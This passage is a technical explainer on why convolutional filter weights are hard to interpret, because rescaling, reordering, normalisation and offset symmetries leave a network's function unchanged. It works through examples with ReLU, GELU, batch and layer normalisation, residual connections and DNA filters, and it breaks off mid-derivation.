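# Why the Filter Weights of Convolutional Networks Are Hard to Interpret: Rescaling, Offsets and Other Changes That Leave the Function the Same

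## What a convolutional filter is, and why its weights are not unique

A convolutional neural network has at least one layer that slides small arrays of numbers across its input and computes a weighted sum at each position. The numbers are the network's weights, which a training algorithm adjusts step by step until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. Engineers use these networks mostly on images, and biologists use them on DNA. Because the arrays are small and have the same layout as the input, they are easy to draw as pictures, and people who want to know what a network has learned often start by looking at these pictures.

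Filter weights are hard to interpret because different weights can produce the same function. For this reason, *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes a network's list of weights as a convenient but imperfect proxy for the function it computes. Part of what a picture of the weights shows may therefore reflect the particular list of weights rather than the function itself.

### The layer as a formula

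The input to a convolutional layer is a stack of arrays, its channels. A colour photograph has three (red, green, blue), and layers deeper in a network may have hundreds. Write $x_c(p)$ for the value of input channel $c$ at position $p$. Before any further processing, output channel $o$ is

$$z_o(p) = b_o + \sum_{c=1}^{C_{\text{in}}} \sum_{u} W_{o,c}(u)\, x_c(p+u).$$

Here $u$ runs over the cells of a small window (nine cells for a 3×3 window) and $p$ over the positions the window can take. The constant $b_o$ is the bias, one number per output channel. The operation is strictly a cross-correlation, the term used in the *Conv2d* documentation of PyTorch, a widely used software library. A convolution in the mathematical sense would flip the weights first. Because this operation does not, a drawing of the weights lines up with the input without being flipped.

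All the weights $W_{o,1}, \dots, W_{o,C_{\text{in}}}$ that produce output channel $o$ make up one *filter*. The grid $W_{o,c}$, which links one input channel to one output channel, is a *kernel*. A filter with a 3×3 window on a colour image has three kernels, one for each input channel. *Structured Output Regularization* (2025) counts its parameters as nine weights per input channel plus one bias, 28 in all. The filter adds its kernels' contributions together. In an example in *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels*, from the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, two kernels contribute 37 and 19 at one position, and only their sum, 56, goes on to the output.

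Researchers use the word "filter" loosely. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *CNN Filter DB*, collected 1,464,797,156 "filters" from 21,436 layers, but each "filter" is a single 3×3 grid, which makes it a kernel. A layer with 64 input and 128 output channels has 128 filters but 8,192 kernels. A finding about kernels may not hold for filters, so it is worth checking which of the two an author counted.

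The rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, replaces negative numbers with zero. Batch normalisation subtracts each channel's mean over the data, divides by its standard deviation, then applies a learned scale γ and a learned shift β. Layer normalisation, in the form discussed here, standardises the values across channels at each image position.

Some networks also split the convolution into two steps. A depthwise convolution applies one kernel to each channel separately, and a pointwise convolution, with a 1×1 window, then mixes the channels. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) shows that with $C$ channels in and out and a $k \times k$ window, this takes $k^2C + C^2$ weights instead of $k^2C^2$. With $k = 7$ and $C = 96$, that is 13,920 instead of 451,584. Each filter in a depthwise layer consists of exactly one kernel, so "filter"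 and "kernel" mean the same thing there.

### The smallest example

Take a one-dimensional layer with one input channel, the filter (1, 2, −1) and no bias. A ReLU follows, and then a next layer that multiplies the result by 3. Let the input be (2, 3, 1, 0, 4). The filter fits at three positions:

- 1·2 + 2·3 − 1·1 = 7
- 1·3 + 2·1 − 1·0 = 5
- 1·1 + 2·0 − 1·4 = −3

The ReLU turns these into 7, 5, 0, and the next layer returns 21, 15, 0.

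Now replace the filter by (10, 20, −10) and the next-layer weight by 0.3. The sums become 70, 50, −30, the ReLU leaves 70, 50, 0, and multiplying by 0.3 gives 21, 15, 0 again. The choice of input has nothing to do with it. For any positive number α,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha z) = \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{w}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha z) = w\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z).$$

The ReLU preserves the factor and the next layer cancels it. Any positive number would work in place of 10, so (1, 2, −1) with 3 is one point on a continuous curve of weight settings that all give the same output. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) calls the full set of such settings the ReLU scale orbit. The orbit has one free positive number for every hidden unit, which in a convolutional network means one for every channel between a convolution and its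 ReLU.

Terin (2026), in *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*, applied 200 random rescalings of this kind to a small trained network with 20 hidden ReLU units and compared the outputs before and after. The mean difference never exceeded 1.14 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is the computer's rounding error.

With a ReLU, the rescaling in this example works only if the factor is positive and any bias is multiplied by the same factor. Suppose the filter has a bias of −6. The three sums are then 1, −1 and −9, and the final output is 3, 0, 0. Multiplying the filter by 10 and dividing the next-layer weight by 10 preserves this output only if the bias becomes −60. If the bias stays at −6, the output is 19.2, 13.2, 0. A negative factor fails even without a bias. Multiplying the original filter by −1 gives (−1, −2, 1), whose sums are −7, −5 and 3. The ReLU changes these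 to 0, 0, 3, and no next-layer weight can turn that back into the original output of 21, 15, 0.

### Exact, exact on some inputs, and merely close

The phrase "do the same thing" has at least three meanings when applied to two sets of weights, and an argument that switches between them usually fails.

In the strictest sense, two settings of the weights represent the same function only if they produce the same output for every input. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) defines a parameter symmetry as a map φ on the weights θ such that $f_\theta(x) = f_{\varphi(\theta)}(x)$ for all inputs $x$ and all θ. Requiring this for all θ excludes coincidences that occur only at special settings. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) give an example in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. The unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(ax + b)$ outputs zero everywhere for both $(a, b)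 = (0, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$, but no rescaling leads from one to the other.

In a weaker sense, two sets of weights are equivalent if they give the same output for every input that can occur. One-hot encoding represents each DNA letter as four numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0, so the four always sum to 1. Adding 5 to all four weights at one position of a DNA filter and subtracting 5 from the bias therefore leaves the output unchanged for every DNA sequence. The outputs of the two versions differ by 5 if the input at that position is four zeros, which encode no letter. *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships* (Posfai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses this weaker sense, defining "gauge freedoms" as changes to the parameters that leave the prediction the same for every sequence over the given alphabet.

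If pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and there is no bias, the filters (−1, −2, −1) and (−3, 0, −5), each followed by a ReLU, both output zero on every image. If the pixel values are shifted to centre on zero, a common preprocessing step, the two filters no longer give the same output on every image. Anyone who claims this type of equivalence must therefore state which inputs are allowed, and that set should follow from how the data are coded, since agreement on a test sample is not enough to establish the equivalence.

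Agreement on average is an even weaker condition. Zhao and colleagues define a "distribution symmetry" as a change that preserves only the expected output over the data. For example, if the inputs (2, 0) and (0, 2) occur equally often, the weights (1, 2) and (2, 1) both give an average output of 3. But the first weights give 2 and 4 on these inputs, while the second give 4 and 2, so they disagree on every input.

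The third sense is approximate. Lindeberg and colleagues took eight filters that earlier work had distilled from the depthwise layers of ConvNeXt, a modern image network, and modelled them with smoothed difference operators from the theory of image scale. A reduced ConvNeXt with these idealised filters classified the ImageNet photographs almost as accurately as one with filters trained from scratch. This is good evidence about which filter shapes are sufficient for the task, but it doesn't show that the learned and idealised filters produce the same function, because two networks can be equally accurate while misclassifying different pictures. Small changes also add up, so a series of approximate equivalences, unlike a series of exact ones, can end far from the original function.

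### Choosing one way of writing the weights

Once we know which weight settings are equivalent, we can agree on one representative, called the canonical form, for each set of them. Physicists, and biologists who have borrowed their vocabulary, call this choice "fixing the gauge". *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) lists three desirable properties of a canonical form: it should be the same for every member of the set, leave as little remaining choice as possible, and be computed by a definite procedure.

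For the running example, three reasonable rules give three canonical forms:

| Rule | Filter | Next-layer weight |
|---|---|---|
| The largest weight in absolute value is 1 | (0.5, 1, −0.5) | 6 |
| The filter has length 1 (root of the sum of squares) | (0.408, 0.816, −0.408) | 7.348 |
| The filter and the next-layer weight have equal length | (1.107, 2.213, −1.107) | 2.711 |

Each rule leads to the same row whether one starts from (1, 2, −1) with 3 or from (10, 20, −10) with 0.3. Gavrikov and Keuper use the first scaling to study the structure of kernels apart from their size. They scale each kernel separately and leave the next layer unchanged, which is fine for studying shapes, but the scaled weights no longer make up the original network. Terin's equal-length rule multiplies the incoming weights, of length $n_1$, by $\sqrt{n_2/n_1}$ and divides the outgoing weights, of length $n_2$, by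 the same factor.

The rows are equally valid, but the choice between them affects how to interpret a single parameter. *Gaugefixer* (Martí-Gómez, McCandlish and Kinney, 2026) gives a very small example. Each sequence is one letter, A or B. The model adds a constant to a parameter for the letter, and it should output 0 for A and 2 for B. In the order constant, A, B, the parameters (0, 0, 2) do this, and so do $(z, -z, 2-z)$ for any $z$. If the two letter parameters must sum to zero, the solution is (1, −1, 1), and the constant equals the average output. If A is instead the reference letter, with its parameter fixed at zero, the solution is (0, 0, 2). The "effect of B" is 1 under the first convention and 2 under the second, but B minus A is 2 under both.

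That difference is an invariant, meaning a quantity that is the same for all equivalent weights. In the ReLU example, the length of the filter times the size of the next-layer weight is an invariant, equal to √6 × 3 ≈ 7.348. An analyst who uses invariants doesn't have to choose a convention, but invariants can lose information. The filters (2, 1, −1) and (1, 2, −1), each with next-layer weight 3, have the same product, but their first sums on the input above are 6 and 7. Two functions must differ if they have different values of an invariant, but they can also differ when the values are equal.

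A canonical form preserves the network's function, since it is itself a complete set of weights that one can load and run. If two networks have the same canonical form, they compute the same function. Different canonical forms show that the functions differ only if the rules behind the form cover every equivalence. Rescaling alone does not, because when a unit outputs zero for every input, its outgoing weights can take any values without changing the function.

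Putting the weights into a canonical form (fixing the gauge) after training leaves every prediction unchanged, but a penalty that pushes the weights towards some convention during training can lead to a different function. When Terin added such a penalty to his training objective, a weak version barely changed the validation error (0.516 against 0.517), and a version ten times stronger raised it to 0.63. Posfai and colleagues make the same point about the common penalty on squared weights, which picks out a gauge but also changes the predictions.

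### Which features belong to the function

Some features of a filter belong to the function the network computes, while others depend only on which of many equivalent sets of weights a person chose or a training run produced. In the toy network, every rescaling preserves the filter's signs and its proportions 1 : 2 : −1, so these belong to the function. Rescaling does change the filter's length, so the brightness of a picture of the filter carries no information until one knows the next layer's weights.

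The next layer's weights have the same problem. Suppose that layer combines two channels, with weight 3 on the one from the example and weight 1 on another. Changing the example's filter to (10, 20, −10) and the two weights to 0.3 and 1 leaves the network's function the same, but an analyst who ranks the channels by the size of their weights would now put the second channel first.

Researchers who analyze filters have to decide which properties of the weights matter, and they often state that choice only in a footnote. Lindeberg and colleagues focus on how the weights of their eight filters vary across space. They treat the overall scale of the filters, and the base level around which the weights vary, as inessential, arguing that other weights and the bias terms can compensate for changes in either. Whether they can do so exactly depends on the surrounding layers and the filter's inputs,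 which a picture of the filter doesn't show.

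## Finding the rescalings and reorderings that a network allows

We can find the weight changes that leave a network's function the same by checking, block by block, which changes to a layer's channels the operations after it can undo. In the toy network above, the next weight could cancel a factor of 10 because the ReLU passed the factor on intact. Some operations pass on more kinds of change than the ReLU does, and others pass on fewer.

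The procedure has five steps:

1. Write down the operations in order, and mark every place where one layer writes a stack of channels and another reads it.
2. At each such place, consider changing the channels by an invertible matrix $A$, the same at every image position. Reordering, rescaling and mixing channels all have this form.
3. Look at the next operation, $\sigma$. A later convolution can undo the change if some invertible matrix $B$ satisfies $\sigma(Az) = B\,\sigma(z)$ for every $z$.
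4. If so, multiply the filters and biases of the writing layer by $A$, and multiply the kernels of every layer that reads the result by $B^{-1}$.
5. Leave the network's input and its final output as they are.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) call the set of all such $A$ the intertwiner group of $\sigma$ in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, and prove that step 4 preserves the network's output on every input. The matrix $A$ acts only on channels, not on positions within a kernel. Kozyra and Bronstein (2026) point out in *Interfaces and Modules* that shuffling the nine cells of a 3×3 kernel produces a different convolution.

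The word "every" in step 4 matters because several convolutions may read the same channel. If the channel is multiplied by 10 and only one of two convolutions that read it has its weights divided by 10, the other receives an input ten times too large. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition under which a symmetry of one part of a network carries over to the whole, which is that the rest of the network depends on the changed weights only through that part's output.

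### Convolution, ReLU, convolution

Swapping two filters, together with their biases, swaps two output channels. Swapping the next layer's kernels for those channels in the same way leaves the network's function unchanged. This works for any activation that treats all channels alike. A layer with 128 channels has 128! ≈ 3.86 × 10²¹⁵ equivalent orders, so a filter's position in its layer carries no information.

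For rescaling, let $a_j > 0$ be the factor on a layer's output channel $j$, and let $b_k > 0$ be the factor that input channel $k$ already carries. The kernel from $k$ to $j$ has to cancel $b_k$ and introduce $a_j$:

$$W'_{j,k}(u) = \frac{a_j}{b_k}\,W_{j,k}(u), \qquad \mathrm{bias}'_j = a_j\,\mathrm{bias}_j.$$

This works because, when the new layer receives the rescaled inputs $b_k x_k$, each $b_k$ cancels, so the sum is $a_j z_j$ and the ReLU outputs $a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_j)$. In the following layer, $a_j$ is the input factor, as $b_k$ was here. The factors on the image's channels and the network's final outputs must be 1. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) prove this rule for convolutional layers in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, and *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) gives the same ratio of two factors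 for fully connected layers.

Under this rule, the kernels can't all be rescaled independently. A layer with 64 input and 128 output channels has 8,192 kernels, which share only 64 + 128 = 192 factors. Multiplying every $a_j$ and every $b_k$ by the same number leaves the kernels unchanged, so only 191 of the factors are independent. Scaling every kernel to the same size generally changes the function, because it takes 8,192 separate factors.

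Suppose filter 1 has kernels of length 4 and 1 on two input channels, and filter 2 has kernels of length 2 and 3. With $b = (8, 1)$ and $a = (1, 4)$, the lengths become 0.5 and 1 in filter 1, and 1 and 12 in filter 2. Filter 1 seemed to depend mostly on the first channel, and now it seems to depend mostly on the second. What stays the same is the cross-ratio

$$\frac{\lVert W_{1,1}\rVert\,\lVert W_{2,2}\rVert}{\lVert W_{1,2}\rVert\,\lVert W_{2,1}\rVert},$$

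which is 4·3/(1·2) = 6 before the change and 0.5·12/(1·1) = 6 after it. So it is meaningful to say that filter 1 favours the first channel more strongly than filter 2 does, but the lengths alone don't show which channel filter 1 favours.

The ReLU does not allow channels to be mixed. Suppose a new channel is $z_1 + z_2$. Its ReLU has a kink where $z_1 + z_2 = 0$, but any combination of $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$ has its kinks where $z_1 = 0$ or $z_2 = 0$, so no later layer can recover one from the other. The largest group of matrices that the ReLU allows therefore consists of reorderings combined with positive factors. *Monomial Matrix Group Equivariant Neural Functional Networks* (2024) states this result in general form.

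Godfrey and colleagues tested this on a five-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They transformed the channels of one layer just before its ReLU, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs. Randomly reordering the channels and multiplying them by positive factors reduced accuracy significantly less than applying random rotations, which mix the channels. The experiment illustrates the claim but does not prove it, because it relied on training to make the later layers compensate.

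Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch of a channel, allows the same changes as the ReLU. Multiplying a channel by a positive factor multiplies the pooled output by the same factor, which isn't generally true of a negative factor. Pooling *across* channels is more restrictive. *Symmetry-Invariant Optimization in Deep Networks* (Badrinarayanan, Mishra and Cipolla, 2015) gives a fully connected example in which pooling takes the larger of two neighbouring units, so both units in a pair have to share one factor.

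### Why GELU allows only reordering

The GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that ConvNeXt uses, is $\mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Suppose some factor $\alpha > 0$ could pass through it, so that $\mathrm{GELU}(\alpha z) = c\,\mathrm{GELU}(z)$ for every $z$. For large positive $z$ the GELU is practically equal to $z$, and this forces $c = \alpha$. Dividing both sides by $\alpha z$ leaves

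$$\Phi(\alpha z) = \Phi(z).$$

Since $\Phi$ is strictly increasing, $\alpha$ must be 1. A negative factor fails because the left side goes to zero as $z$ increases, while $\mathrm{GELU}(z)$ grows without limit.

Doubling the input to GELU does not double its output. GELU(1) is 0.841, while GELU(2) is 1.954, well above twice 0.841. GELU(−1) is −0.159, while GELU(−2) is only −0.046, so here doubling the input moves the output towards zero. Mixing is also ruled out, because *Relative Representations* (2024) reports that for ReLU, GELU and sigmoid, every allowed matrix is a reordering times a diagonal matrix. Since GELU does not allow rescaling, the diagonal entries must be 1, which leaves only reordering.

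In a plain convolution–GELU–convolution block, then, changing a filter's length changes the function, because the length determines which part of the GELU curve the channel's values fall on. Tanh allows only a change of sign. Because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, a filter can change sign if the next layer's kernels for that channel change sign too.

### Convolution followed by batch normalisation

After training, batch normalisation is fixed arithmetic. Write $w \star x$ for the convolution sum of one filter. Let $\mu$ and $v$ be the stored mean and variance, and let $\sigma = \sqrt{v + \varepsilon}$, where the small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The layer then computes

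$$y = \gamma\,\frac{w \star x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta = \Big(\frac{\gamma w}{\sigma}\Big) \star x + \Big(\beta - \frac{\gamma\mu}{\sigma}\Big).$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary convolution with *folded weight* $\gamma w/\sigma$ and a folded bias. (If the convolution has its own bias, the folded bias also includes that bias times γ/σ.) The network's output depends on the raw filter only through these two quantities, so any change to $w$, γ, β, μ and $v$ that preserves both leaves the output exactly the same.

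Multiplying the filter by any non-zero α changes the mean to αμ and the variance to α²v. Dividing by the new standard deviation removes the size of α but leaves its sign, so γ has to change sign when α is negative, but the next layer doesn't change.

The filter (1, 2, −1) from the last section gave the sums 7, 5 and −3, whose mean is 3 and whose standard deviation is 4.320. With γ = 2 and β = 1, and ignoring ε, the folded weight is (0.463, 0.926, −0.463) and the folded bias is −0.389. The filter (−10, −20, 10), with a stored mean of −30, a standard deviation of 43.20, γ = −2 and the same β, gives the same folded weight and bias. Light and dark are swapped between pictures of the two raw filters, and only the sign of γ shows which picture matches the channel's actual response.

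Badrinarayanan and colleagues go further, allowing the factors to be "any real number" while leaving γ and β unchanged. *Understanding symmetries in deep networks* (2015) extends their claim to SegNet, a convolutional network that labels the parts of road scenes. But a factor of zero deletes the filter, and a negative factor reverses the sign of the channel's standardised response, which an unchanged γ doesn't correct. The survey by Zhao and colleagues lists only positive factors, though negative ones also work if γ changes sign too.

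The constant ε causes a small error if one simply scales the stored variance by α². The folded weight then changes by the factor

$$\sqrt{\frac{v + \varepsilon}{v + \varepsilon/\alpha^2}}.$$

With $v = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, a common setting, α = 10 enlarges the folded weight by a negligible 0.0005%. But α = 0.01 shrinks it by 4.7%, and for a nearly constant channel with $v = 10^{-5}$, even α = 10 enlarges it by 41%. In a finished network, storing $\alpha^2(v+\varepsilon) - \varepsilon$ as the new variance avoids the error, as long as that number isn't negative. This doesn't work during training, because the layer recomputes the variance from each batch.

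Networks commonly follow a convolution with batch normalisation, a ReLU and another convolution. Each channel then has two independent free factors. One multiplies the raw filter, and the normalisation cancels it. The other is a positive factor on γ and β, which passes through the ReLU, and the next convolution cancels it. Folding the normalisation into the first convolution removes only the first factor. The folded filters still obey the $a_j/b_k$ rule, so folding alone doesn't make the sizes of two filters comparable.

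### Depthwise convolution followed by layer normalisation

Lindeberg and colleagues list the operations in a ConvNeXt block in order: a depthwise convolution, layer normalisation, a pointwise convolution, the GELU, a further normalisation of the channels against each other, a second pointwise convolution and a residual connection. The layer normalisation standardises the channels at each image position, then multiplies each channel by its own γ and adds its own β.

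Multiplying every depthwise kernel and bias by the same positive factor also multiplies the mean and standard deviation by that factor, so normalisation cancels it. A shared negative factor also cancels if every γ changes sign. As with batch normalisation, ε leaves a small error.

Scaling one channel alone can change the normalised values of every channel. Suppose three channels have the values (1, 2, 6) at some position, which normalise to (−0.926, −0.463, 1.389). Doubling the third kernel changes the values to (1, 2, 12), which normalise to (−0.805, −0.604, 1.409).

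Later weights can't repair this. A second position with the values (−9, −8, −4), each 10 less than at the first position, has the same normalised values in the original network, (−0.926, −0.463, 1.389). With the third kernel doubled, its values become (−9, −8, −8), which normalise to (−1.414, 0.707, 0.707). The repair would have to map two different triples to one. The γ and β of the first channel would have to map both −0.805, the normalised value at the first position, and −1.414 to −0.926, which is possible only if γ is zero. The pointwise convolution mixes channels, but it can't do it either. Normalised triples all lie on a circle, and adding every possible constant to the original three values produces triples in the altered network that cover half of that circle. The repair would have to map this half circle to one point, and a linear step that does so maps every normalised triple to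 that point.

Lindeberg and colleagues count on later weights to compensate for the filters' scale, and they are right if all the filters are scaled by a common factor. If the factors differ, the compensation is approximate, and how well it works depends on how much changes at once. If 96 channels have values of about equal size around zero, doubling one of them raises the standard deviation by only about 1.5%, and halving that channel's γ compensates for most of the change. Scaling every kernel to the same length before clustering gives each of the 96 its own factor, which can change the statistics far more.

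In ConvNeXt, dividing each input channel by the factor that its depthwise kernel gains also fails to compensate when the factors differ between channels. The input channels belong to a stack that runs through a whole stage of the network, and a layer normalisation is applied to that stack at the end of the stage, so again only a factor common to all channels leaves the function unchanged.

Other parts of the block allow more freedom. We can multiply the γ and β of channel $c$ in the layer normalisation by any non-zero factor if we divide the pointwise weights applied to channel $c$ by the same factor. The GELU sits between the two pointwise convolutions, so the channels there can only be reordered.

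### Two convolutions with nothing between them

Some networks place a 1×1 convolution directly after a $k \times k$ convolution, with no activation in between. Step 3 of the procedure then imposes no restriction, and any invertible matrix $M$ is allowed. If $W(u)$ is the matrix of first-layer weights at cell $u$, and $V$ the matrix of the 1×1 convolution, the change is

$$W(u) \to M\,W(u), \qquad \mathrm{bias} \to M\,\mathrm{bias}, \qquad V \to V M^{-1}.$$

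The product $V M^{-1} M\,W(u) = V\,W(u)$ is unchanged. With 64 intermediate channels, $M$ has 4,096 free entries, whereas a ReLU would have left 64 free factors.

The effect on pictures can be drastic. Take the two Sobel kernels, the standard detectors of horizontal and vertical change in brightness:

$$G_x = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 & 1\\ -2 & 0 & 2\\ -1 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_y = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 & -1\\ 0 & 0 & 0\\ 1 & 2 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

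Replace them by half their sum and half their difference:

$$D_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1 & 0\\ -1 & 0 & 1\\ 0 & 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad D_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 1\\ -1 & 0 & 1\\ -1 & -1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

These are diagonal edge detectors. If a channel of the 1×1 convolution had weights $p$ and $q$ on the Sobel outputs, its new weights are $p + q$ and $p - q$. For $p = 3$ and $q = 1$ they are 4 and 2, and

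$$3G_x + G_y = 4D_1 + 2D_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -4 & -2 & 2\\ -6 & 0 & 6\\ -2 & 2 & 4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Two analysts could look at the same function and disagree, one reporting that the layer detects horizontal and vertical edges and the other that it detects diagonal ones. The function does determine the combined filter $V\,W(u)$, so that is the filter to draw. If there is batch normalisation between the two convolutions, it needs to be folded into the first one before they are combined.

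A depthwise convolution restricts $M$, because the transformed layer must also be a depthwise convolution. Each depthwise kernel applies to its own input channel, so a mixture of two kernels would need two input channels. If a pointwise convolution follows directly, $M$ can still multiply each depthwise kernel by any non-zero factor, but it can't mix them.

### Residual connections

A residual connection adds a block's input to its output. Suppose a channel carries the value 5 and the block adds 2, giving 7. If only the block's contribution is multiplied by 10, the sum becomes 25, and no fixed factor in a later layer can recover the original sum for every input. If both parts are multiplied by 10, the sum is 70, and the next layer can divide it by 10. All layers that write to the same channels must therefore be reordered and rescaled in the same way. Layers inside the block whose channels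 are not part of the addition can still be reordered and rescaled independently.

Kozyra and Bronstein wrote a program that traces a network's code, collects the constraints from each operation, and finds which channel stacks must change order together. In ResNet-18, a standard image network with 20 convolutions, it finds 12 independent stacks, three in each of the four stages. In the first stage, two of the three lie inside the two residual blocks. The network's first layer and the last convolution of each block all write to the third, a shared stack of 64 channels. Reordering the filters of only one of these three convolutions changes the network's function.

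In ResNet-18, each of these convolutions has its own batch normalisation before the addition. The shared scale therefore applies to γ and β, and so to the folded filters, while each raw filter can still be rescaled independently. The shared order applies to all of these, including the raw filters.

In a grouped convolution, each output channel takes input from only a small group of input channels. Channels can therefore be reordered within a group, but individual channels cannot move between groups. ResNeXt-50, a grouped relative of ResNet, has 53 convolutions but 1,029 stacks of channels that can be reordered separately, most of them 4 to 32 channels wide. Whole groups can also be swapped if everything attached to them moves too.

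The operations around the shared channels also determine whether it makes sense to inspect them one at a time. Godfrey and colleagues counted the channels of a ResNet-50 that respond to a recognisable concept, then rotated the channels so that each became a mixture, and the count fell. Rotation did not lower the count in a modified ResNet-50 without the activation after the addition, which fits the derivation that the shared channels can be mixed freely when that activation is absent. ConvNeXt also has no activation there and gave the same result, even though its depthwise convolutions process each channel separately and so rule out exact mixing. A restriction on the weights therefore doesn't seem to make single channels easier to interpret by itself.

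### The cases in one table

| Block | Allowed change to the channels in between | What else must change |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution, ReLU, convolution | Any order; a positive factor per channel | Kernel from $k$ to $j$ times $a_j/b_k$; bias times $a_j$ |
| Convolution, GELU, convolution | Any order; no factors | Next layer's kernels follow the order |
| Convolution, tanh, convolution | Any order; a sign per channel | Biases and next layer's kernels follow order and sign |
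| Convolution, batch normalisation | Any order; any non-zero factor α per channel | Mean times α, variance times α², γ times the sign of α; small error from ε |
| Depthwise convolution, layer normalisation | One non-zero factor for all channels; order only together with the input channels | Biases take the factor; every γ changes sign if it is negative; small error from ε |
| $k \times k$ convolution, then 1×1 convolution directly | Any invertible mixing $M$ | Biases times $M$; next layer times $M^{-1}$ |
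| Residual addition | The same order and scale for every layer that writes to the channels | Every layer that reads the channels compensates |

When several rows apply to the same channels, only the changes that all of them permit are allowed. Applying a random allowed change and comparing the outputs before and after, as Terin did for the ReLU, usually reveals a forgotten bias or skip connection immediately.

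### Whether the list is complete

Kozyra and Bronstein call parameter symmetries, as defined in the last section, *universal*, and equivalences that hold only at particular weights *accidental*. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) uses the terms "static" and "dynamic" for the same distinction. The table lists universal symmetries because they follow from the architecture alone.

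For plain ReLU networks, the list of universal symmetries is complete under a mild smoothness condition. Deng and colleagues consider every map of the weights that preserves the function at all settings and is quasianalytic, meaning that its Taylor series at a single point determines it everywhere. They prove that each such map is a reordering of channels combined with positive rescaling. The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual blocks with at least two channels in every hidden layer. It doesn't cover normalisation layers or two convolutions in a row, so the last four rows of the table rely on separate derivations, which show that the listed changes preserve the function but don't rule out others. Zhao and colleagues describe whether the known symmetries are complete in general as an open question.

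Even in a plain ReLU network, accidental symmetries can enlarge the set of equivalent weights. If two filters are identical and the next layer gives them weights 3 and 1, then 2 and 2 would do as well, and so would 10 and −6. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* describes less obvious cases:

- If a channel and a channel in the next layer are never positive together, the weight between them can generally change a little without any effect. Either the first sends a zero, or the second outputs zero whatever it receives.
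- If the values that reach a layer always satisfy a linear relation, the filters that read them are ambiguous, because one can add a multiple of the relation to a filter. The constant that one can add at each position of a DNA filter comes from such a relation, though there the coding of the input guarantees it.

In every fully connected ReLU network with at least one hidden layer, the parameter settings with hidden symmetries fill a region of positive volume. The same paper proves that settings without hidden symmetries also fill such a region if no layer is narrower than the input. Its estimates at random starting weights suggest that networks without hidden symmetries become rarer with depth and more common as the input and the layers widen together. These experiments don't address how often trained convolutional networks have hidden symmetries.

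One accidental symmetry is easy to derive and easy to miss. The output of a ReLU is never negative. If a filter in the next layer has no negative weights and no negative bias, its sum is never negative either, so its own ReLU does nothing. Two such channels $h_1$ and $h_2$ can mix. Replace $h_1$ by $h_1 + h_2$, and change the weights that read them from $(w_1, w_2)$ to $(w_1, w_2 - w_1)$:

$$w_1(h_1 + h_2) + (w_2 - w_1)h_2 = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2.$$

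Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) call such units "linear" in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* and show that these units also make sign changes possible. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = z + \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$, the sign of an ordinary ReLU filter can flip without changing the network's function if the linear units can supply the missing $z$.

Gegenfurtner and colleagues also show that the block-by-block procedure can miss some equivalent settings. They construct networks in which the function of each pair of consecutive layers determines that pair's weights up to order and scale, but the function of the whole network does not determine all the weights in this way. A later layer can hide part of what an earlier one computes, which allows weight changes that inspecting neighbouring layers won't reveal. For three-layer networks with a bottleneck, at all but exceptional weights,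 they describe every equivalent setting and give a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether two settings compute the same function. Their networks are fully connected, so the algorithm does not directly apply to deep convolutional networks.

A computer can also search for symmetries. Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a small auxiliary network to propose changes to the weights. Training penalises this network if a proposed change alters the loss, or if two changes made in succession don't combine into another change of the same family. They report finding symmetries in several architectures, including pretrained transformers.

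The search looks for changes that preserve the loss on a finite batch of data, which is a much weaker requirement than preserving the function. The same paper gives a formula for how much weaker. In a network with one hidden layer of $H$ units, and a batch of $k$ inputs with $k < H$, one can change $H - k$ of the units freely, and the outgoing weights of the other $k$ can generally compensate exactly on that batch. With 64 units, nine inputs and one output per unit, and a batch of ten examples, 540 of the 640 weights are free. The changed network's outputs will usually differ from the original's on an eleventh example. A symmetry found this way is therefore only a candidate until someone has derived it for all admissible inputs, and only then does it belong in the table.

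## When adding a constant to a filter changes nothing

Every change in the table above relies on a later operation to undo it. A constant can be added at each position of a DNA filter without a later operation to undo it, because the four inputs at each position always sum to 1.

Let $x_a(q)$ be the input for letter $a$ at position $q$ of the sequence, and let $W_a(j)$ be the weight that a filter of length $L$ gives to letter $a$ at its own position $j$. The filter computes

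$$z(p) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{L}\sum_{a} W_a(j)\,x_a(p+j).$$

Now add a constant $\delta_j$ to all four weights at position $j$, and do so at every position. The sum changes by

$$\sum_{j}\sum_{a}\delta_j\,x_a(p+j) = \sum_j \delta_j \Big(\sum_a x_a(p+j)\Big) = \sum_j \delta_j,$$

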